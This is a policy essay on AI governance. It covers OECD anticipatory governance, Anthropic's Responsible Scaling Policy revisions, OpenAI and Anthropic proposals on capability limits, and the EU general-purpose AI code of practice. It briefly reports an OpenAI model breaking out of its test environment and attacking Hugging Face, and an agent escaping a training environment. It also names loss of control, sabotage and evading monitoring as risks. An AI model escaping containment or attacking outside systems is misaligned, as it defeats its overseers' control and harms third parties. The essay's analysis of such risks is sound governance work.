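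A regulatory sandbox is an example of "agile" regulation. A regulator lets a few firms test a product for about six months, waives certain rules and gives them legal advice. It then uses the results to decide whether the law needs to change. Norway opened one in 2020 for AI projects that use personal data.

The OECD's guidelines for responsible business apply earlier in development. The OECD expects companies to look for possible harms before they cause them, and suggests that an AI developer set limits on what it will build and consult the communities its product would affect. It also expects investors to put pressure on the companies they fund. In 2023 Norway's $1.4 trillion wealth fund announced that it would ask companies to show they were managing the risks of AI. Investors can apply this pressure while a company is still deciding what to make, but the guidelines do not require them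 to.

### The AI Incidents Monitor

Strategic intelligence includes a working tool, the AI Incidents Monitor, which the OECD launched in November 2023. Machine learning models search reputable news outlets around the world for reports of AI incidents and hazards, and classify them. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system causes harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to harm. A government can use the monitor to see, for example, whether reports of voice-cloning fraud are becoming more common.

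Perset and colleagues say the monitor can also detect weak signals of future threats. Their example is a news article headlined "How gun-toting robot dogs could become weapons of mass destruction". The article is about the future, but the signal was no longer very weak, because a journalist had already imagined the threat and a news outlet had published it.

Relying on the news limits the monitor in other ways. As Perset and colleagues acknowledge, its data are probably incomplete and may not be representative. A country with few technology reporters will seem to have few incidents, and a rise in the count may mean only that editors have become more interested in AI. The monitor would also miss a near-accident inside a company unless somebody told the press. The OECD planned to add court rulings, decisions by public oversight bodies and reports from the public, which would reduce some of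 these problems.

The monitor mostly records what has already happened, so it suits adaptive governance better than anticipatory governance. Perset and colleagues therefore want governments to use it alongside technology assessment and foresight.

### A new label for existing work

Perset and colleagues describe their work as mapping existing initiatives, and the dates support this. The OECD adopted its AI Principles in 2019, five years before it published the framework, and the incidents monitor, the expert group and the Norwegian sandbox are also older, so the framework cannot have caused any of them. The report's new practices are mostly small extensions, such as the extra data for the monitor and a plan to adapt the business guidelines to AI.

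There is a case for mapping existing AI governance onto the framework. A separate OECD summary of the framework explains that where rules and principles already exist, as they do for AI, governance may mainly involve filling gaps and co-ordinating, and a map can help officials find those gaps. But Perset and colleagues listed something under every heading and seldom asked whether it was good enough.

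Engagement is the weakest example. The stated standard is demanding: governments should consult citizens only when their views can influence the decision, and should involve them from the moment the agenda is set. The instruments listed include weekly blog posts and a LinkedIn community of more than 30,000 members. The bodies described as collaborative consist mainly of government officials and experts, though trade unions and civil society groups have seats in some. A later OECD post, *How anticipatory governance can lead to AI policies*, gives "educating the public through blog posts like this one" as an example of engagement. Wilsdon and Willis would have recognised this as the older British approach of teaching a public that officials considered ignorant.

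The 2025 report also contains little about the most capable models. It does not use the words "catastrophic", "existential" or "frontier", or discuss capability thresholds, and it mentions advanced systems mainly when describing the Bletchley summit and the G7 code. Severe risks appear only in a box that reprints a list from the OECD's expert group. The list includes disasters in critical systems, AI whose objectives conflict with human values, and companies racing to release products without spending enough on safety. The group's proposed responses include tests of capabilities and "red lines" that would rule out certain uses. Perset and colleagues do not work out what any of the five elements would require of a company about to release a dangerous model.

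### The existential risk project

The omission is odd, because the OECD's foresight on AI began with extreme risks. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, it held a closed workshop as part of a project on global existential risks. According to the OECD (2023), the participants came from Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and the Oxford and Cambridge centres that study threats to humanity, among other places. One participant, Joslyn Barnhart of DeepMind, later co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*. The participants agreed that AI could pose critical and perhaps existential risks that deserved governments' attention, and they wanted governments to prevent a few companies from gaining too much power.

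The OECD promised to consult more widely, and in July 2023 it set up the Expert Group on AI Futures. According to the OECD (2023), the group began with 54 members from at least 21 countries. Their expertise ranged from healthcare to philosophy. One of the group's three chairs is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for warning that people could lose control of AI.

The group's members set its priorities by scoring 131 items (43 possible risks, 21 benefits and 67 policy solutions) from 0 to 10 on two questions (OECD, 2024). The first was how important it was for governments to focus on the item, considering how large its effects might be and how likely they were. The second was how much a group of like-minded governments could do about it, assuming they had the political will. The OECD also measured how much the members disagreed, because an average of 5 could mean that everyone gave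 a 5 or that half gave 0 and half gave 10.

Measuring disagreement opens up a question, in Stirling's sense, but the OECD's next step closed it down. To sketch desirable and undesirable futures, the OECD took the top fifth of items by importance and kept those that also scored in the top half of the scale for what governments could do. This would have excluded a risk that scored 9 for importance and 3 for action. Some of the worst risks may be of that kind, and governments might want scenarios about them because nobody knows what to do.

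Members also disagreed about what to work on. One wanted to debate AI's broad effects on society before the narrower subject of safety, and pointed out that poorer countries had different needs. Another replied that work on safety would help governments become able to regulate at all. The final priorities in the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024) reflect both views. Its ten priority risks include inequality, cyberattacks and the concentration of power, and its ten policy priorities include clearer liability rules and investment in AI safety.

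### Four speeds

The group's next project narrowed the subject again. In March 2025 the group's chairs proposed scenarios for how capable AI might become, from a plateau to a transformation. The OECD (2025) reports that several members found this too limited, because the future would also depend on who controlled the leading models, how widely people used them and how governments responded. Some added that policy lessons would be hard to draw without that context. Others wanted few variables, to keep the scenarios rigorous and comparable. The compromise was to start with the capabilities of frontier models and leave their use in society for later.

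The first stage came out in February 2026. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, drew on published research, interviews with nine technical experts and comments from the expert group. They rated AI on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and handling objects, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. The leading systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on everything. The four scenarios for 2030 are:

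- **Progress Stalls:** AI stays at about its 2025 level and needs a lot of help from people.
- **Progress Slows:** AI is a useful assistant for well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days.
- **Progress Continues:** AI can do many digital jobs that take a professional a month, working within limits that people set.
- **Progress Accelerates:** AI matches or surpasses people at most or all mental tasks.

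Each scenario has variants. In one variant of Progress Continues, AI is clever but forgetful. One variant of Progress Accelerates ends in superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the most capable people at nearly everything.

To make the scenarios more concrete, Hobbs and colleagues extended METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. For software tasks, that length had doubled roughly every seven months in recent years. The Progress Accelerates scenario assumes that each doubling comes 10% faster than the one before. If the first took seven months, ten doublings would take less than four years, compared with almost six at a constant rate, and would raise the length from one hour to about a thousand.

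Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities to their four scenarios and concluded that the evidence could not rule out any of them. The experts they interviewed mostly expected an outcome between Progress Slows and Progress Continues, but had little confidence in their forecasts.

For software, the lowest scenario, Progress Stalls, was already out of date when the paper appeared in February 2026. In it, AI can complete four-hour programming tasks in 2030, twice the length that Hobbs and colleagues took as current, based on evidence up to October 2025. By February, METR's figure for the length of task AI could complete was 12 hours.

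A more basic limitation is that the four scenarios differ only in how fast AI advances. Hobbs and colleagues discuss regulation, ownership and public opinion mainly as factors that might speed up or slow down that progress. The Government Office for Science, by contrast, wrote scenarios in which equally capable AI leads to different societies. An official who reads only the OECD's scenarios can consider how quickly to prepare, but gets little help working out what purposes people might want AI to serve.

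The scenarios have nevertheless reached people who work on frontier risk. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* notes that the scenarios contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, and members of that report's writing team had helped with the scenarios. Hobbs connects the OECD's two lines of work, having attended the 2022 workshop as an adviser at a philanthropic organisation, joined the OECD's foresight unit and commented on *Steering AI's Future*. A lack of colleagues who studied frontier models therefore does not explain why the 2025 report left them out.

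### Anticipation as prediction

"Anticipatory governance" has other meanings in AI policy. In the World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), written with the OECD, it refers partly to using AI for foresight. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Winter and Bullock use the term for something they oppose.

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI ask how governments should prepare for AI that might change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They reject leaving such AI to the market because it would have military uses that no government could ignore. They group the precautionary principle and anticipatory governance together as reasons people might give for the opposite approach, which is to adopt strict rules as soon as possible.

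Winter and Bullock see supporters of the precautionary principle as pessimistic about technology, whereas supporters of anticipatory governance trust regulators to predict where technology is going and write good rules in advance. Winter and Bullock think that governments have been "terrible at it". Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. They add that rules are hard to change once they exist.

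This objection is fair when applied to detailed rules that depend on a forecast, but Guston and the OECD both reject prediction as the basis of anticipatory governance. Someone exploring several futures in 1992 might have asked what would happen to the law if people copied music on computers. Winter and Bullock accept that some anticipation is unavoidable, since their plan assumes that transformative AI may come and will have military uses.

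Under this plan, governments would spend heavily now on the ability to regulate later. They would require reports from the leading developers, protect whistleblowers, test models, hire experts, write if-then rules and let agencies update legal definitions. A Californian bill vetoed in 2024 shows why definitions need updating. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

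Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare for many scenarios instead of planning for only one. Much of their position is close to Collingridge's corrigibility and to what STS scholars mean by anticipatory governance. They reject that term but keep responsiveness and much of the exploration.

Winter and Bullock worry about rules that outlast their purpose, and would hold back most restrictions until the need is clear. Collingridge worried that the technology itself would become hard to change. If a government waits until the harm from companion chatbots, for example, is beyond doubt, it may have excellent information and full legal powers, but it will have to take the product away from millions of people who depend on it. Better preparation would shorten the delay but would not remove this problem.

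The public has a smaller role in Winter and Bullock's plan than in the STS version. Companies would publish some information, which researchers and campaigners could examine. Winter and Bullock recognise that flexible definitions give power to unelected officials, so they would limit that power and have Congress and the White House supervise it. This is a serious form of democratic control, but it comes after developers have chosen what to build. The OECD asks governments to involve people before then, though most of the AI examples it found do not.

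## Anthropic's capability thresholds, 2023 to 2026

Winter and Bullock want governments to write if-then rules for AI, but companies had already written some for themselves. Anthropic published the first of these, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to strengthen its safeguards once a model could do certain dangerous things, and to pause if those safeguards were not ready. It dropped the promise to pause in February 2026.

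Holden Karnofsky explained the general idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. For example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must ensure that ordinary users cannot easily get that help from it. People can agree to this whether they expect such a model next year or never, because the promise requires little if the ability never arrives. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, later joined the company and led the rewrite of its policy.

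### Threshold, test, safeguard, pause

Anthropic (2026) describes the first version as an attempt to deal with risks that did not exist when its staff wrote it but could emerge quickly. The staff named a capability, such as biological knowledge good enough to help someone make a weapon, and tested models for it, at first every three months. Once a model reached the threshold, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model's weights. If it could not do that in time, it had to pause development and deployment.

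Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail, but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about what such models could do.

An if-then commitment still requires some forecasting, because a developer needs enough warning to have safeguards ready before a model reaches the threshold. The first version of Anthropic's policy therefore required tests that would give a warning while models were still about a sixfold increase in scale away from being dangerous. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that a review in October 2024 found lapses. In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to give this margin and could not confidently predict it with their methods. They had also finished one round of tests three days late. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and extended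 the interval between tests to six months.

### The decision of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not established that the model had passed the capability threshold requiring them. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models but could not do so for Opus 4.

Anthropic's models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing them does not show that a model can help a beginner make a weapon, so Anthropic could not show that the risk was high either. It calls this position a "zone of ambiguity". A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results.

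A company might adopt safeguards before it knows whether a model has passed a capability threshold. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that the safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent $1 billion of expected harm if the model had passed. They are then worth buying whenever the chance that it has passed is above 5%, so the company can justify them without settling the question if it can't bring its estimate of that chance below 5%.

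The main new safeguards were classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers, and block material that could help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also tightened its security, but about a week earlier it had amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

The threshold led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 with protections that earlier models had not needed. That is a larger effect than most public exercises at AI companies have had. But it did not join anticipatory governance with work on frontier AI risk, because Anthropic's account mentions only its own evaluations and no findings from social scientists or the public.

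### Nordmann's "if" and Anthropic's

It is reasonable to call a threshold policy anticipatory governance because it offers a way around the Collingridge dilemma. People choose the response early, while few customers and investors depend on the product, and carry it out once the evidence is available.

Nordmann doubts that preparedness needs any knowledge of the future. His 2007 paper on the ethics of nanotechnology, *If and Then*, attacked a different use of "if" and "then". A writer might begin with "if nanotechnology lets people live for centuries" and conclude that society must decide now who should get the treatment. The first half of the argument introduces something that may never happen, but by the second half the reader is treating it as a fact that creates duties today. Nordmann thought this diverted ethical attention from real technologies that needed it.

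Anthropic's commitment was supposed to stay conditional, so the company had no duty to apply ASL-3 safeguards to a model that plainly lacked the dangerous knowledge. Nordmann's objection does apply to the preparation, because the company has to pick the capabilities, design the tests and build the classifiers before any model is dangerous, and that work takes staff and money away from harms unrelated to those capabilities. But the preparation also made it possible for Anthropic to act in May 2025.

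In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met one of its thresholds, for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, without waiting to observe that capability. It made the declaration in a filing to the American securities regulator, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), and based it on "what we expect from future models" and its rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

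Acting on a forecast is reasonable when observation may come too late, and AI that speeds up its own development is probably the clearest example. But acting on a forecast also raises Nordmann's complaint again, because an expected capability now creates a present duty. How much this matters depends on the duty, which Anthropic had made much less demanding nine months earlier.

### What version 3.0 changed

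Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that language. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, examined the changes for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

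Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will keep at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. It has moved the protection of model weights against theft by governments to its recommendations for the industry, along with the requirement that, at certain thresholds, a developer give a "strong argument" that its models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely.

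Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public but non-binding goals, and Risk Reports, which are due every three to six months. The reports assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explain why the company went ahead. They also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, if those pose significant extra risk.

Under Anthropic's old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. For the new threshold,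 Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Roadmap. Its Risk Reports may include some of what an affirmative case would have contained.

### The reasons and the critics

Anthropic gives three reasons for the rewrite. First, ambiguous test results made a weak public case for action. Second, the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little progress at the federal level. Third, one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that the top level in its security framework, protection against the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible".

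Pausing is also much more expensive than adding a classifier. If a pause cost Anthropic $2 billion in sales, the loss would exceed the $1 billion of harm in the invented example, even if Anthropic were certain that its model was dangerous. Most of the harm would fall on other people, and a rival might release a similar model anyway. Anthropic argues that falling behind would leave it unable to do safety research and put less responsible companies in the lead. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

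Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to agree with much of it. They had never thought a pause was likely. The policy had an escape clause, which in 2023 applied only in an "extreme emergency". The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic had kept the promise and relied on the clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk, even if they added a lot. Williams and Freund think admitting the constraint is better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow, and they value the new reports.

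They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a costly signal that the company thought the danger was real, while a report in which it says the risk is too high but defends the release will attract much less notice. Other critics say Anthropic let people believe the commitment was binding, and some insist the commitment was stronger than the company now suggests. Anthropic failed to correct that impression, so the critics have good reason to discount its next promise.

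Williams and Freund also argue that if competition is the obstacle, as Anthropic says, the company should campaign harder for regulation. They add that it could have made unilateral promises that imposed little burden, such as minimum spending on the Roadmap's goals or board approval before it releases its most capable models.

The table lists the main changes in each version up to May 2026.

| Version | Date | Main change |
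|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Introduced thresholds, safety levels and the pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Made testing more flexible and widened the escape clause |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; split the one for AI research |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the pause; added Risk Reports and the Roadmap |
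| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold and that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Gave a trust more power over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest that Anthropic (2026) listed in December.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects part of Anthropic's board, and its members have no financial stake in the company. Under version 3.2, the trust can now ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers. This partly answers the complaint that Anthropic assesses its own work, but the complaint still applies to the Roadmap. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed a goal on automated red-teaming in October, almost three months early, after comparing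 its system with its own bug bounties.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold describes something a model can do. A risk threshold sets how much expected harm is acceptable. Expected harm depends on what the model can do, but also on other factors, including safeguards and the number of people who want to do damage.

In a hypothetical case, 50 people a year try to make a biological weapon. Each has a one in 10,000 chance of success with existing tools, and an unprotected model would raise it to four in 10,000. The model would add 50 × 3/10,000, or 0.015, successful attacks a year. If classifiers prevented nine-tenths of those, the model would add 0.0015 a year, or roughly one attack every 670 years.

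Evaluators can help estimate how much the model raises an attack's chance of success, which is what a capability threshold concerns, but no test can settle whether one additional attack in 670 years is acceptable. Anthropic mostly describes acceptable risk in words instead of numbers. Its industry recommendations aim to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. In its headings, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, calls the expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) "low" and severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment "very unlikely". Readers can check the reasoning behind these words, but people may reasonably disagree about how low the risk should be.

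It also matters whether a company counts overall or marginal risk. If a rival already offers an unprotected model that is just as helpful to attackers, the marginal risk of releasing a second one is close to zero, even though the overall risk is high. Every company can make this argument about its rivals. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover both measures, and if a decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the board and the trust must approve the report. This is a sensible check on an argument that is easy to abuse, but the board and the trust still answer to nobody outside the company's own structure.

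### Anticipation, reflexivity, responsiveness and inclusion

Anthropic's policy has a mixed record on the four standards of responsible innovation. It does well at anticipating the few harms it names. Version 3.0 added sabotage by AI systems but dropped radiological and nuclear risks, along with references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing without making them a formal category. Anthropic did not explain why it dropped them. Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to doubt that these risks could be catastrophic. Five months after version 3.0, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The attack was not catastrophic, but it weakens the case for removing cyber operations.

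Anthropic is more reflexive than most companies. It published its lapses, compared its original hopes for the policy with what happened, and admitted that its own rules gave it bad incentives. But it questioned the means more than the purpose. The argument for version 3.0 of the policy rests on the belief that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, and Anthropic is badly placed to judge that belief because its business depends on it.

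Responsiveness is the hardest to score. In May 2025 Anthropic changed a product to fit its rule, which is what Stilgoe and his colleagues meant by responsiveness. In February 2026 it changed the rule itself as the difficulties of keeping it drew nearer. Both changes responded to new information, and it would be foolish to make a policy that nobody could revise. But an early commitment is useful only if it holds when it becomes hard to keep, and Anthropic can amend its commitments at any time.

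The Collingridge dilemma takes another form here, because the company that promised to stop also comes to depend on the technology. In the commentary *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

Inclusion is the weakest of the four dimensions. Anthropic's staff can report violations anonymously, and most staff can read the Risk Reports unredacted. Outside reviewers must be experts in AI safety. Anthropic says readers prompted two clarifications in version 3.1, but its log up to version 3.3, in May 2026, has no record of public consultation on what the thresholds should be.

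### Other companies and state law

Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", and to some extent it did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted broadly similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. Williams and Freund worry that other companies could also copy Anthropic in weakening their commitments, but skip the new reports.

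California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act have made part of the practice law by requiring developers of frontier models to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. The European Union's code of practice includes similar requirements.

In California's law, elected representatives also decided what counts as a catastrophe, a question companies had previously answered for themselves. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly by size, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It leaves each large developer to set its own capability thresholds and does not specify what probability of catastrophe is too high. A developer must follow the framework it publishes, but may change it if it publishes the new text with its reasons.

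Anthropic meets these duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and still calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The laws require disclosure, but Anthropic can revise its more ambitious promises.

### The coordination gap

Even if every developer kept its promises, each would mainly have planned for its own models. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that company policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what companies, cloud providers and governments would do together when prevention fails. Existing frameworks lack explicit triggers, for example, for a model that copies itself out of a laboratory but cannot improve itself further, or for serious psychological harm to a vulnerable group from long use of chatbots.

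Mengesha calls this a structural problem. Everyone benefits from preparation, but the burden falls on whoever slows down or keeps staff on standby. In experiments on climate cooperation, people also stopped contributing when they didn't know where the dangerous threshold was, even when they understood the stakes.

A simple example shows one reason. Ten companies can each pay $1 million into a safety fund, and each will lose $5 million if the fund falls short of what is needed. If they know the fund needs exactly $10 million and nine have paid, the tenth will pay too, since $1 million saves it $5 million. Now suppose the amount needed is equally likely to be any whole number of millions from $6 million to $15 million. The tenth payment makes a difference only if the amount is exactly $10 million, a one in ten chance, so it is worth $500,000 to the company but costs $1 million. Each company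 has the same reason not to pay, although together they would do better to pay the full $15 million than to lose $50 million.

This supports Anthropic's complaint that ambiguous capability tests make joint action harder to argue for. Mengesha proposes a remedy that does not depend on better tests. A public authority would keep a registry of scenarios, and companies, cloud providers, operators of vital infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for every scenario, stating what they would do, what would trigger it and what resources they would use. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts before a crisis. It could reward good plans with access to public computing power or lighter regulation, and hold bonds that a company would forfeit if it failed to act.

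Mengesha thinks that transparency without legal commitment may already improve coordination a lot. That looks optimistic, because Anthropic published its intention to pause and then withdrew it. The bonds would matter more than transparency. The proposal is closer to anticipatory governance than the company policies are, since it explores many futures and would include measures of social impact among the triggers. But an independent technical panel would choose the scenarios, and the public might be able to read them but not help write them.

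### Shared limits

In November 2026 the two leading companies began to discuss common limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI argues that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid being left behind. It says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

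The proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed it as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". This criticism is too harsh if the companies go on to fill in the details, but until they do, the commitment depends on a threshold with no number.

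OpenAI suggests perplexity as the yardstick, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. If the model typically gives the correct next word a one in four chance, its perplexity is 4. At one in three, it is 3, so lower is better. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that publishing the company's figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its position, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

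Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the details:

- **It misses later training.** OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.
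- **It is easy to game.** A developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable.
- **It could shift the risk.** Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards. Kaplan thinks this stage may be more likely to produce behaviour that people did not intend.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are harder to agree on than a single number, but a limit is of little use if the more capable model can fall below it. Anthropic has its own proposals for slowing down. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a speed limit on self-improving AI among the principles for legislation put forward by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic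 also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development, according to *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026).

### Who has been asked

The exchange between Pachocki and Kaplan is about how to measure capability and does not settle which level of capability is worth the danger. Both companies acknowledge that the stakes extend beyond their customers. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says that it considers the world at large when it aims to ensure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs", but it makes that assessment itself, on the world's behalf.

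OpenAI has gone further in principle. It wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) that people around the world should "democratically decide" on the bounds for AI systems, and that it did not yet know how to design a process for this. Its later experiments have dealt with how chatbots should answer. In November 2026 it again held that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but Constantin reports no procedure for finding out what society thinks.

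Some of the questions would suit a public panel fairly well, because they need little technical knowledge. One is whether a company may release a dangerous model because a rival's is just as bad. Another is who, besides the company, must agree before it weakens a promise that other people relied on. In February 2026, Anthropic answered the first by requiring approval from its board and its trust, and the second by publishing a new version.

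## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union has tried to give rules like Anthropic's a firmer legal basis through a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from hundreds of participants, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the code explains how to comply with a law that binds companies whether or not they sign. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety and security chapter the "clearest articulation to date" of what the EU expects frontier developers to do.

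### Systemic risk and 10²⁵ operations

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk". According to Filodiritto's *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*, such a risk has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through products other companies build on the model. The impact may come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act also requires the risk to be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

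The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The code's drafters assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement published with the final text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the Act's threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures of capability, and give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

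### Thirteen chairs and a thousand participants

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to run four working groups. Some of them had worked on opposite sides of the divide between safety and ethics. The vice-chairs of the governance group included Markus Anderljung, a lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Anka Reuel, who led the survey of how developers report bias and other social impacts. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, led the group on technical safeguards.

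Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part in the plenary, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) reports 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Participants came from industry, universities and civil society, and most could comment through surveys and working group meetings. Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs.

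The workshops had a practical purpose, since only the companies could tell the drafters whether a measure would work inside a laboratory. But the workshops also let the companies explain their objections in person and answer questions about them, which is hard to do in a survey. The consumer organisation BEUC, which had contributed since September 2024, nevertheless welcomed the chairs' openness in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025).

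By the standards of responsible innovation, this was broader inclusion than any company had attempted when setting its thresholds, though those consulted were mainly organisations and experts. The AI Act had already settled the main structure, so participants could debate how companies should manage risky models but not whether to build them.

### From a list of risks to a release

A company that signs the safety and security chapter must write a framework explaining how it will manage systemic risks, and confirm it at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. Suppose the company has a new model that is very good at writing software. It would have to take these steps:

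1. **Identify the risks.** Every company must assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others.
2. **Build scenarios.** For cyberattacks, the company might describe a criminal gang that uses the model to find flaws in hospital software.
3. **Analyse each risk.** The company tests the model, gathers other evidence, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Its tests must include open-ended ones that look for unexpected behaviour.
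4. **Set acceptance tiers.** It defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explains how it uses them to decide what risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin.
5. **Decide.** It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, and assess it again.
6. **Report.** It gives the AI Office a report justifying the decision, without redactions except where national security law requires them.
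7. **Monitor and update.** After release, it collects evidence from users and gives outside evaluators free access. It normally updates the report on its most capable models every six months, unless their capabilities and behaviour have not changed.

The company must also report serious incidents, within two days if its model helped to disrupt critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

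Much of this resembles Anthropic's policy, but under the code a company must defend its reasoning to a regulator. It still decides where to put the tiers and how much risk to accept. It also has to estimate when its models will pass the next tier, which is the kind of prediction that Nordmann and Guston distrusted. The code's "scenarios" are routes to a harm the company has already identified. They aren't used to explore what different groups of people might want from AI, as scenarios in anticipatory governance are.

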